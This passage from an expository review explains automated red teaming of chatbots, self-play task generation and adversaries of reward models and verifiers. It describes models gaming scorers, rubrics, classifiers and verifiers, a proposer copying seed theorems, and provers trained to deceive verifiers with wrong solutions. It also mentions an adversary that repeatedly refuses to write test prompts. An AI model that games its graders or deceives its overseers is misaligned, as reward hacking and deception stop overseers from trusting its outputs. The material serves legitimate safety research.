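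In the invented language, which rules out ambiguous outputs, solvers rewarded for the real output did not collapse even without the check, but solvers rewarded for agreement did.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the check matters more than the reward. The evidence is strong for Python programs, where removing the check lowered results by more than 60 percentage points with every reward they tried, while changing the rewards with the check in place lowered them by at most four. The conclusion also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that rewarding validity alone worked almost as well as rewarding difficulty.

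The results in the deterministic language support a narrower conclusion. Without the check, the solver's reward determined whether accuracy stayed near its starting level or fell well below it. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself serves as a validity check because it can't produce ambiguous answers. But solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed in the same language, so unambiguous answers were not enough to prevent collapse. It is also unclear how much the check helped the other solvers, whose accuracy was 0.61 with it and 0.58 without it. Each accuracy comes from 150 test tasks and has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the two are hard to distinguish.

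The experiment also compared different sources of the correct answer while keeping the difficulty formula fixed. In all seven runs, the proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate, even for tasks the solver never solved. This failure reward is highest for programs whose output nobody could predict. A formula like Absolute Zero's would have removed the reward for programs the solver never got right, but a program with a random output that the solver sometimes guessed would still have earned a high reward.

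Checking the proposer's tasks against the truth can make training worse. When the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no validity check, training on Python collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used the real output. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a single wrong answer. In the deterministic language, however, the same combination ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

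A check that fails only part of the time can still cause a collapse. Pu and colleagues let through a fixed fraction of the Python programs that should have been rejected, using the rewards based on agreement and the proposer's claims. Accuracy was still 0.65 when 20% got through, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. There was a warning sign at only 5%, where the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44 while accuracy on the test barely changed.

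The collapse took longer to show up in the average over a broader set of tests. At 40%, this average was still slightly above its starting level, even though the model could no longer do the task it was training on.

Even with a strict check, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data late in the run, and progress stalled once the solver had practised the stored ones. Accuracy was lower when the researchers relaxed the check. After 150 steps with the strict check, they began to let through 5% of the invalid programs, and by step 500 accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for the run that kept the strict check.

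### Rewarding tasks that help with other problems

A task can be valid and suitably difficult without teaching anything useful. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that R-Zero's reward has this problem when used to teach a model to use tools, because the reward measures only how uncertain the solver is. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure usefulness by comparing how two sets of problems would change the solver.

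Training on any problem moves the solver's parameters in some direction. That direction comes from the *gradient*, which describes how the solver's error on the problem would respond to a small change in each parameter. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task and g_ref the gradient for a set of reference problems that the developer wants the solver to get better at. A small training step of size η on the proposed task reduces the error on the reference problems by approximately

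η × (g · g_ref),

where the dot denotes the inner product. CompassPlay's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

(g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

The score is 1 if the tasks would change the solver in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents the proposer from raising a positive score just by writing tasks with large gradients. Only valid tasks that the solver sometimes solves are eligible.

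This estimates learning progress without extra training. A method called SOAR measures progress directly by training a copy of the solver on each group of tasks and checking how much it improves. In the CompassPlay researchers' own version of SOAR, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours (processing hours multiplied by the number of processors), while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95.

In the main experiment, the tasks were Absolute Zero's programming tasks, and the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw.

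| Training | Average on coding tests | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solver, and proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Solver, and proposer rewarded for gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The gains over the difficulty reward were 1.5 points in coding and 2.65 in mathematics. The coding result was consistent across three runs, but the mathematics scores varied between runs by about as much as the gain. Calculating the gradients increased the compute for each run by about a third. With both methods limited to 69 GPU-hours, the lead was 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The difficulty reward again improved little on training the solver alone, and in mathematics it gave no improvement.

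### Copied theorems

The researchers also tested CompassPlay on theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a new one. The reward compared the gradient for the new theorem's proof with the gradient for the seed's proof, instead of using a separate reference set.

The easiest way to match the seed's gradient is to submit the seed again. By the 75th round of training, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, meaning they shared more than 80% of their distinct symbols and words with the seed. In an earlier round that the researchers examined closely, 77.5% were identical to the seed except for variable and theorem names. A proposer rewarded for difficulty produced almost no copies.

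Lean had accepted the proofs of these theorems, and the solver did not always succeed on them, so neither the validity check nor the limits on the solve rate could exclude them. In the programming experiment, the proposer could not copy the reference problems because it had never seen them.

The researchers multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the share of distinct symbols and words that the two theorems have in common. An exact copy receives no reward, and a theorem with 90% overlap receives a tenth of the reward it would otherwise get. With this factor in place, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from the 60th round onward. A proposer could in principle defeat this measure by renaming everything, which lowers the overlap without changing the mathematics. The researchers standardised the names in the theorems from one round, compared them with their seeds, and found that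 only 1% were renamed copies.

When the reward combined novelty with difficulty, the solver took 93 rounds to prove as many of the 3,323 target theorems as it did in 150 rounds with difficulty alone, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. But the final difference was small, at 2,031 theorems against 2,010, and each method was run only once. Rewarding novelty alone worked poorly, leaving the solver an average of 8 theorems behind the difficulty reward over the first 115 rounds, while the combined reward put it 14 ahead.

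### Replacing the solver with a prediction

Measuring the solve rate can be slow. A model can take tens of minutes to repair a bug in a large project, and the proposer may need thousands of tasks scored. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced these attempts with a prediction.

They first had the solver attempt a large collection of generated tasks. They then trained a small classifier to predict which tasks were useful, meaning that the solver succeeded in one, two or three of eight attempts. They chose this range because Wei and colleagues had found that solve rates within it earned the most reward. For software bugs, where attempts are slower, they used three attempts and counted one or two successes as useful. The classifier's input was the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original proposer as it read the task. Because the copy was frozen,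 the proposer could change the score only by writing different tasks.

The classifier was only 59% to 66% accurate on balanced tests, where guessing would score 50%. It still roughly doubled the share of useful programming tasks, from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Part of this increase came from the penalty for invalid tasks. For the smaller solver, the share of valid tasks rose from 67% to 91%, so among valid tasks the useful share rose only from about 15% to 22%.

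Wolf and colleagues also trained a proposer using real attempts by the solver instead of the classifier's predictions. The solver made 53,664 attempts during this training, compared with 22,592 for training the classifier, and 14.0% of the proposer's tasks were useful. Real solve rates should be more accurate than predictions, but this reward was either 1 or 0 depending on a noisy count of successes, while the classifier gave every valid task a graded score.

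The proposer also learned to exploit the classifier. After training, about 74% of its programming tasks for the smaller solver were on sorting and ordering. Before training, the most common topic made up 32%. Many of the tasks scored well with the classifier but were not useful to the solver. This resembles the single-skill strategy that Wei and colleagues described in theory, but here it resulted from a flaw in the prediction of difficulty.

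When the task was fixing software bugs, the proposer made many of them too hard for the solver. In projects the proposer had not trained on, the share of valid bugs that were useful rose from 9.8% to 19.6%. But the share that the solver never fixed rose from 18% to 61%, while the share that it always fixed fell from 72% to 20%. The classifier had steered the proposer away from easy bugs without reliably separating difficult ones from those beyond the solver's ability. The starting figure of 9.8% is only 6 of 61 bugs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

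A stronger KL penalty kept the tasks more varied but reduced the share that were useful. Another remedy was to train two classifiers and use the lower of their scores, so that the proposer had to satisfy both. For the smaller solver, using two classifiers reduced the share of tasks on the most common topic only from 74% to 69%, and the share of useful tasks fell from 20.0% to 17.3%.

Wolf and colleagues then collected tasks that the original classifier had wrongly scored as useful and trained an additional classifier to recognise them. When they used the new classifier's score as the only reward, the proposer stopped writing sorting tasks and wrote very easy text-manipulation tasks. Almost all were valid, but the solver succeeded in all eight attempts on 89% of them, and only 1.8% were useful. Using the lower of the two classifiers' scores as the reward worked much better. In a single run,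 15.3% of the tasks were useful, and the most common topic made up 32% of tasks, the same share as before training.

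## Experiments with agents trained to test language models

Developers train adversaries to look for harmful behaviour in chatbots, such as encouraging someone to harm themselves. The adversary, usually a language model itself, writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a classifier or another language model scores the reply. Developers call this automated red teaming. They use a model to score the replies because a simple program cannot check for such behaviour in the way it can check whether repaired software passes its tests.

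*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces the set-up to a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues. In the simplest version, the adversary writes many prompts and the developer keeps those whose replies the scorer flags. Reinforcement learning also uses the scores to train the adversary to write more prompts like the successful ones.

The usual reward for a prompt x, as Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) define it in *Stable-GFlowNet*, is

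R(x) = E[T(x, y)],

where y is the target model's reply and T is a score between 0 and 1 for how bad the reply is. The formula takes an average because the target model may reply differently each time.

This is a failure reward, which in the maze examples was highest for mazes with no exit. Language models rarely face an equivalent of these impossible mazes, because they can nearly always give an acceptable reply, even if only by declining to help. The best attainable result is then a success, so the failure reward equals regret. This holds only if the scorer is right, because an adversary can also earn reward when the scorer wrongly flags a harmless reply.

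Several of these experiments use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares prompts written for the same goal. If rᵢ is the reward for prompt i, r̄ the group's average and σ its standard deviation, the prompt's *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

Suppose one prompt in a group of 16 succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The successful prompt has an advantage of nearly 4, and the others each have an advantage of about −0.25. Training makes the adversary more likely to write the successful prompt and slightly less likely to write the others. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the adversary learns nothing from the group.

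### When almost every prompt fails

Suppose that one in 10,000 of an untrained adversary's prompts succeeds. A group of 16 prompts then has a 0.16% chance of containing a success, and a round of 96 such groups has only a 14% chance. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann described the reward for very rare behaviours as "pretty, pretty sparse". Transluce, the non-profit research lab where she works, introduced a reward called the *propensity bound* in 2025 to deal with this sparsity.

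The method uses a helper model that shows the behaviour more readily than the target model does. The adversary writes a prompt and the helper replies. Let p(y) be the probability that the target model would have given the same reply, and q(y) the probability that the helper would. In the form that Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) give in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, the adversary then earns

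λ·S(y) + log p(y) − log q(y),

where S is the score for the reply and λ is the weight on that score.

A language model assigns a probability to each successive word, so a developer with access to those probabilities can calculate p(y) for a reply the target model has never given. Suppose the target model would give a particular dangerous reply once in a billion attempts to one prompt and once in a million to another. A thousand attempts at each would almost certainly produce no failures, so the ordinary reward would be zero for both. If the helper gives that reply equally often to both prompts, the propensity bound gives the second a reward that is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9, so the adversary can improve its prompts long before any of them produces a failure.

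### Why the reward is a lower bound

The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. If E_q is the average over the helper's replies and E_p the average over the target model's, then

E_q[λS(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)] ≤ log E_q[e^(λS(y)) · p(y)/q(y)] = log E_p[e^(λS(y))].

The last step works because weighting each of the helper's replies by p/q makes it count as much as it would among the target model's replies. (If the helper would never give some replies, the right-hand side is larger still, so the bound holds.) The final expression increases when the target model's replies show the behaviour more often or more strongly. An adversary with a high average reward has therefore found a tendency of the target model itself, at least as the scorer judges it.

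In the simplest case, every reply from the helper shows the behaviour. The average of log p(y) − log q(y) over the helper's replies is then at most log P, where P is the target model's total chance of showing the behaviour. Suppose only three replies show the behaviour. The target model gives reply A three times in a million, B once in a million, and C with probability 10⁻²⁰, so P is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The average depends on how the helper divides its replies among the three.

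| Helper's replies | Lower bound on P |
|---|---|
| 75% A, 25% B | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% A, 50% B | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100% A | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% A, 50% C | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The bound is exact when the helper produces the bad replies in the same proportions as the target model, and nearly useless when the helper often produces replies that the target model would almost never produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) similarly requires a helper used to estimate P directly to show the behaviour more often while roughly preserving the relative probabilities of the bad replies.

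To estimate P directly, a tester weights each of the helper's bad replies by p/q, the same correction that Uesato and colleagues used for the simulated humanoid. But if the helper gave reply A only 1% of the time and B otherwise, a sample of 50 would contain no A about 61% of the time, and the estimate would then be a quarter of the true value. The logarithm is more useful as a reward for the adversary, because an improvement from one in a billion to one in a million is a large gain in the logarithm but less than 0.000001 in plain probability.

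The average reward can also be written as λ times the helper's average score, minus the KL divergence of the helper from the target model. The adversary can raise it by finding prompts that make the target model behave like the helper, but also by finding prompts to which both models give the same harmless reply. The weight λ determines which kind of prompt gets the higher reward. Suppose a bad reply scores 1, and the helper always gives one particular bad reply, which the target model gives one time in a million. The reward is then λ − 13.8. With λ = 10 this is −3.8, so the adversary would do better with a harmless question, whose reward is about zero. With λ = 20, the reward for the dangerous prompt is 6.2.

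### Results with the propensity bound

Transluce trained adversaries with this reward against four openly available model families: Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the adversaries found previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. This shows that the method can find rare failures, but only a comparison with another reward would show how much the bound contributes.

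Burzyński and colleagues compared adversaries trained with the propensity bound to adversaries trained directly on the score, and got mixed results. They trained adversaries on eight goals at once and tested them on 39 others. Against one target model, those trained with the bound succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 7% for those trained directly on the score. Against another, the figures were 63% and 56%. But when they trained a separate adversary for each of several goals chosen for their difficulty, the average success rate with the bound was close to zero in 11 of 12 tests, and direct training did no better.

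In the single-goal runs, the adversary often kept refusing to write test prompts. Correcting the refusals did not reliably fix these runs, and neither did using larger groups of prompts. Training on several goals may help because the adversary can apply what it learns from succeeding at easier goals to harder ones.

### Why the adversary repeats itself

Once an adversary begins to succeed, its prompts often become more alike. Its expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for individual prompts,

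Σ π(x)R(x),

where π(x) is the probability that it writes prompt x. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary earns the most by always writing the best prompt. If several prompts are equally good, a mixture earns no less than one of them alone, but it earns no more either. Nothing then pulls the adversary back if chance leads it to favour one.

The table shows how often an ideal adversary would write each of three prompts under different objectives. In the KL column, the reference policy uses all three equally often and the penalty's weight is 0.05.

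| Prompt | Reward | Highest reward | Reward with a KL penalty | In proportion to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100% | 87% | 37.5% |
| B | 0.8 | 0% | 12% | 33.3% |
| C | 0.7 | 0% | 2% | 29.2% |
| *Average reward* | | *0.90* | *0.89* | *0.81* |

A developer would usually prefer the last column, even though it has the lowest average reward. A target model trained only to resist prompt A may still fail on B and C.

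### Rewards for variety

One remedy is to reward the adversary for trying new attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) gives two examples from 2024: Hong and colleagues added a novelty objective, and Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks that differed from past attempts.

The size of a novelty bonus is hard to choose. Suppose the adversary earns 1 for success and a bonus w for a new prompt. Repeating a prompt that always works earns 1, while a new prompt that works with probability s earns s + w on average. The adversary keeps exploring only if w is greater than 1 − s. If new prompts rarely work, w has to be close to 1, and a new prompt that fails then earns almost as much as an old one that works.

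CompassPlay multiplied success by novelty to stop its proposer from copying theorems. Doing the same with prompts removes the reward for new but useless ones. It also makes rewards rarer, because a prompt has to be both new and successful. With either formula, the reward for a prompt changes during training because it depends on what the adversary has already written.

Another approach, quality-diversity search, keeps an archive of varied prompts. Rainbow Teaming, for example, fills a grid of fixed styles and topics with prompts. Kwon and colleagues argue that these methods often struggle to find the most damaging prompts, because they rely on the ability of a language model that isn't being trained.

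### Sampling in proportion to reward

Kwon and colleagues train the adversary to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, as in the last column of the table. They build on generative flow networks, a family of methods with the same aim. Earlier versions had to estimate Z, the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, and errors in that estimate made training unstable. Stable-GFlowNet compares prompts in pairs instead. For prompts x₁ and x₂, the training loss is

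[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

If both probabilities are proportional to reward, Z cancels and the loss is zero. Prompt A above should be 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely as prompt B. An adversary that writes A nine times as often as B has a loss of about 4.3, and training pushes the two probabilities closer together. Kwon and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero only when every prompt's probability is proportional to its reward, if all rewards are positive and the adversary could write any prompt.

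This objective is vulnerable to large numbers of bad prompts with small rewards. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers may give gibberish an arbitrary score of 0.2 to 0.3. If there were 1,000 gibberish prompts with a reward of 0.2 each, their total reward would be 200, compared with 2.4 for A, B and C together. The adversary would write the three useful prompts only about 1% of the time.

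They therefore use a reference language model to find the least likely words in each prompt, and set the reward to zero if the average log-probability of those words is too low. A KL penalty would also discourage gibberish, but it would lower the reward for any readable prompt to which the reference model assigned a low probability. They also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may come only from randomness in the target model's replies or the classifier.

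With these changes, the method found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier flow network, and had a success rate of 92%.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Tava tracked how varied an adversary's prompts were throughout training, in three runs with different random seeds. The adversary, a model with 14 billion parameters, earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In each round, it trained twice, each time writing 16 prompts for each of 96 goals. The target model then trained to refuse the prompts that had succeeded. The adversary's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.005. In the idealised formula, this weight multiplies the probability of a successful prompt by e²⁰⁰ before rescaling, so the penalty would hardly restrain the adversary.

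After every update, the adversary wrote eight prompts for each of 26 other goals. A separate model converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and Tava calculated the average distance between prompts written for the same goal. He divided this by the untrained adversary's average distance to get the share of the original variety that remained. He measured success against a frozen copy of the original target model, so the figures do not depend on how much the target had learned.

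| After 24 updates of the adversary | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety retained | 64% | 60% | 62% |
| First-attempt success, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success, after training | 73% | 58% | 81% |
| Near-duplicate prompts, before training | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Near-duplicate prompts, after training | 21.2% | 19.2% | 13.0% |
| Most common strategy's share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

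A shorter experiment could have pointed to the opposite conclusion. Variety rose at first in two of the runs, to 141% of its starting level in one and 166% in the other. Tava's criterion for a loss of variety required a clear fall below 75% along with continued success, and no run met it until the final check after 12 rounds.

The two measures of variety in the table also give different results. Runs 1 and 3 kept almost the same share of their variety when measured by distance, but one strategy accounted for 79% of successes in run 1 and 32% in run 3. Prompts can have similar wording but use different strategies, or use the same strategy in different words, so a developer who relies on one measure could miss an important loss of variety.

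Some of the measured loss came from longer prompts. Average length roughly doubled in runs 1 and 3, and longer prompts tended to be closer together even before training. When Tava compared prompts of similar length at the final check, the runs retained 71%, 68% and 72%. The decline remained, but the margin of error now included values above 75%.

Every run used the same reward, the same weak KL penalty and a target model that was also learning. Variety fell as success rose, but no run used a novelty bonus or a fixed target, so the experiment doesn't show that the success-only reward caused the fall. Tava also decided to stop, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that variety was clearly below 75% in all three runs, which makes the final figures look more certain than they are.

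### Training one tester for many goals

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted an adversary that could test for any unwanted behaviour a developer described in ordinary language. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model. For each training goal, a larger language model wrote specific examples of the behaviour and a rubric for recognising it. Another model then used the rubric to judge the target model's replies.

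The reward scheme that worked best had three levels:

- −0.2 if the adversary's output was badly formatted and contained no usable prompt
- 0 if it contained a prompt that failed
- 1 if the prompt succeeded.

The small penalty can teach the adversary only about formatting before its first success. Once all its outputs are usable, the reward is as sparse as it would be without the penalty.

On new prompts for the training goals, the best adversary succeeded 85% of the time, up from 34% before training. On goals it had not trained on, it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%, and another version reached 38%. A language model judged the first test with the same kind of rubric as in training, while the second test used separate detection programs. The smaller gain on the second test could therefore mean that the adversary generalised only partly to new goals, or that some of its apparent success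 on the first test came from satisfying the rubrics rather than achieving the goals.

On average, the untrained model's successful prompts were slightly more varied than those of the best trained adversaries, so reinforcement learning alone did not increase variety. Among the trained adversaries, however, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied prompts. An adversary with little variety would do poorly across many goals, which may explain why success and variety rose together here but moved in opposite directions in Tava's runs.

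When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for diversity, some adversaries became both more varied and more successful on new goals, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor adversaries. The reward's average effect would therefore be misleading, and a developer using it would need to train several adversaries and test each one.

### When the adversary exploits the scorer

Sparse rewards make errors in the scorer more dangerous. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is a real failure, and the scorer catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless replies. About 100 of every 101 flagged replies will be harmless. An adversary trained on these scores learns mostly from the scorer's mistakes, and may become very good at causing them before it finds many real failures.

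Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while building *WeirdChat*, Transluce's public catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six models. Their automated search often exploited gaps in the scoring rubrics, especially when the behaviour was hard to produce. An early rubric for self-harm, for instance, counted "applying ice to skin" as a harmful recommendation.

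To repair the rubrics, people labelled whether each conversation the search had found really showed the behaviour. When the judge disagreed with a label, a language model revised the rubric, and this process continued until the judge consistently matched the human labels. Using conversations from the search matters because a random sample of replies might contain none of the cases in which the rubric was wrong.

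Padmakumar and colleagues saw more gaming in early experiments, where they trained an adversary on a single goal and used one of the detection programs as the reward. The adversary wrote simpler prompts and exploited the detector more often. They found no significant gaming when they used many goals and varied rubrics, and they suggest that this variety limited it. Both the number of goals and the kind of scorer changed, so it is unclear which change helped more.

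A scorer can also check for something other than what the developer wanted. For some of the new goals, both the trained and untrained adversaries had a success rate of zero. The language model that expanded each goal into detailed instructions had changed its meaning, so the adversary was looking for a different behaviour from the one the detector checked for. A developer who hadn't examined the prompts could have mistaken these zeros for evidence that the target model was safe.

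### Success rates and ordinary use

As with other adversaries, a high success rate does not mean that the target model often fails in ordinary use. For a given prompt x, let e(x) be the chance that the target model shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the prompt's elicitation probability. The two rates are

adversary's success rate = Σ a(x)e(x)

failure rate in ordinary use = Σ u(x)e(x),

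where a(x) is how often the adversary writes the prompt and u(x) is how often users do. Training changes a(x) to favour prompts with a high e(x), whether or not anyone else would write them.

An adversary's success rate can even be higher on the model that poses less risk. Suppose an adversary finds a kind of prompt on which model 1 fails 80% of the time, but only one ordinary prompt in ten million is of that kind. On model 2, it finds a kind that causes failure only 5% of the time but makes up one ordinary prompt in 10,000. These prompts would cause about 0.08 failures per million ordinary prompts on model 1 and 5 per million on model 2.

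The success rate also depends on the strength of the search. *BLOOM-WILT* compares two automated testers on the same models: a standard one, and one that learns from its earlier conversations and samples the target model's replies more selectively. On a test for encouraging self-harm, the second tester raised the average presence of the behaviour in one model from 51% to 100%. It scored higher than the standard tester in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and changed which models ranked as safest.

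The success rate also depends on the number of attempts per goal. In Tava's second run, the adversary's first prompt succeeded against the target model for 58% of the goals, but at least one of its eight prompts succeeded for every goal.

Resampling gives a more useful figure for an individual prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues generated many replies to the prompts in their catalogue and found that some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others consistently. Resampling estimates e(x) but not u(x). Schwettmann pointed out that methods like Transluce's can reveal which situations produce a behaviour without showing how likely those situations are in the real world. Weighting each failure could in theory correct for the adversary's choices, but this requires knowing how often users write each prompt, and most long prompts will never occur twice in exactly the same words.

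Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search not for exact wording but for categories of query that are broad enough to occur in real use and specific enough to cause failures reliably. A developer with access to real conversations could count how often each category occurs and measure its failure rate. Where real conversations are unavailable, Schwettmann suggests simulating users, which allows comparisons between models but makes the results depend on how realistic the simulated users are.

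## Experiments with adversaries of models that grade answers

An adversary of a chatbot can earn reward by exploiting mistakes in the model that scores the replies. Some researchers make such a scoring model, or *grader*, the target. The grader is either a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people would prefer, or a *verifier*, which predicts whether an answer is correct. Developers train language models to earn high scores from graders, so a language model can learn to exploit a grader's faults. An adversary of a grader writes answers and should earn reward when the grader approves a bad one.

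### Why high scores are not enough

Let R be the grader's score for an answer and Q the answer's real quality on the same scale. The natural reward is one-sided, max(0, R − Q), because the dangerous error is a score that is too high. But Q is hard to measure, and a developer who had an easy and reliable way to measure it would have little need for the grader. Without Q, the adversary's reward is R, and an excellent answer earns as much as a bad one that fools the grader.

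In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. A model that gets only that pair right earns full reward. The experimenters can distinguish this from real success because they know the whole answer.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training agents to find weaknesses in reward models. A person would review the failures and add them to the reward model's training data. Human judgement would supply Q, but they warned that this might require more feedback than was practical to collect. They also reproduced a result from Atari games, in which an agent was trained on a frozen reward model and its predicted score kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. The experimenters could see the problem because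 Atari games provide a score that doesn't depend on the reward model.

Training for high scores is also an inefficient way to find faults. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a reward model's scores for three times the duration that gave the best results. The language model successfully attacked the reward model on only 8% of prompts, or 3% under a stricter definition of success. Many of its answers were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

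### Rewarding convincing wrong answers

In school mathematics, a program can check an answer against the known one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used such checks to train a language model, the *prover*, against a smaller verifier. Before each problem, they instructed the prover to be helpful or sneaky. It earned reward for convincing the verifier, with a correct solution if helpful and a wrong one if sneaky. The researchers wanted a verifier that was harder to fool and solutions that were easier to check.

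Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The sneaky prover earns

- V′ if V′ is positive and the answer is wrong
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the answer is correct
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative.

For the helpful prover, the first two cases are reversed.

Under these rules, a correct solution with V′ = 0.5 earns the sneaky prover −0.5, which is more than the −1 it gets for a wrong solution that the verifier rates below average. The theory behind the game requires any wrong solution to earn the sneaky prover more than any correct one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward with that property, which gave the verifier's score for every wrong solution and −2 for every correct one, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style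 instead of checking the mathematics. A small classifier could easily tell the roles apart throughout training with this reward, whereas with the first reward it could do little better than guess by the last round.

Each round of training had two phases:

1. The verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, taken from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained on a separate set of problems, switching at random between the two roles, until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

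Both models were then reset to their original parameters, and only the verifier's training data changed. Keeping solutions from earlier provers helps prevent the cycling seen in evolving populations.

### What the verifiers and people could detect

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them and counted the training steps each needed to find a successful attack. The number generally rose from round to round. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack still succeeded until round 4.

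When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model like itself. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both results.

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to get correct answers eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions, which people judged less accurately and more slowly. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, even though the helpful prover solved more problems.

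Sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to judge, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

Telling a model to deceive a verifier is a weaker test than training it to do so. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a language model argued for wrong answers to difficult science questions and convinced a smaller verifier in 6% of 198 runs. When the model was also told that the verifier was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9%, but the difference could easily be chance. A model that adapts to the verifier might do much better.

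### The cost in accuracy

Making solutions easy to check lowered the prover's accuracy, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the earlier prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee divided the work between two models, a solver and a translator. They trained the solver only for correct answers and then froze it. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. The adversary is a sneaky translator, which receives the correct answer so that it can argue for a wrong one.

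The solver was correct on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game. This is good evidence that translation need not reduce accuracy, but they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

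Their reward has a weakness when the solver is wrong, because it gives the faithful translator more for a convincing case for the wrong answer than for an unconvincing one. A faithful translation then gets −v′ if the verifier rates it above average, where v′ is the number of standard deviations above the average, and −2 otherwise. With the four translations per problem that they used, v′ cannot exceed about 1.7, so −v′ is always higher than −2.

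### Rewarding a single wrong step

A *process reward model* grades each step of a solution, so it can catch a mistake even when the final answer is correct. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained an adversary to take a correct step from a known solution and introduce an error. The adversary earns

- 1 if the new step is wrong and the grader accepts it
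- 0 if the step is wrong and the grader rejects it
- −1 if the step is still correct.

A program determines whether the step is wrong by comparing it with the original, using algebra, numerical tests and checks on units. It also requires the new step to resemble the original, so the adversary can't earn reward with irrelevant text. These checks make the reward practical, but they limit the search to errors close to a known solution.

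The adversary's errors became subtler during training. One problem asked for the chance of rolling a 2 on a die whose faces change after the first roll. Early in training, the adversary miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly calculated the chance for each of the two possible outcomes of the first roll, but averaged the two equally although one outcome was twice as likely as the other. This gave 1/4 instead of 2/9.

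Graders help a language model choose between possible steps as it solves a problem. Juneja and colleagues report that their grader improved accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier process grader, though the unweighted average of the scores they list gives a gain of about 2.3 points. In further training, a 12-billion-parameter model rewarded with the grader's scores solved 86.8% of the problems in one mathematics test, compared with 83.0% with the earlier grader and 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers.

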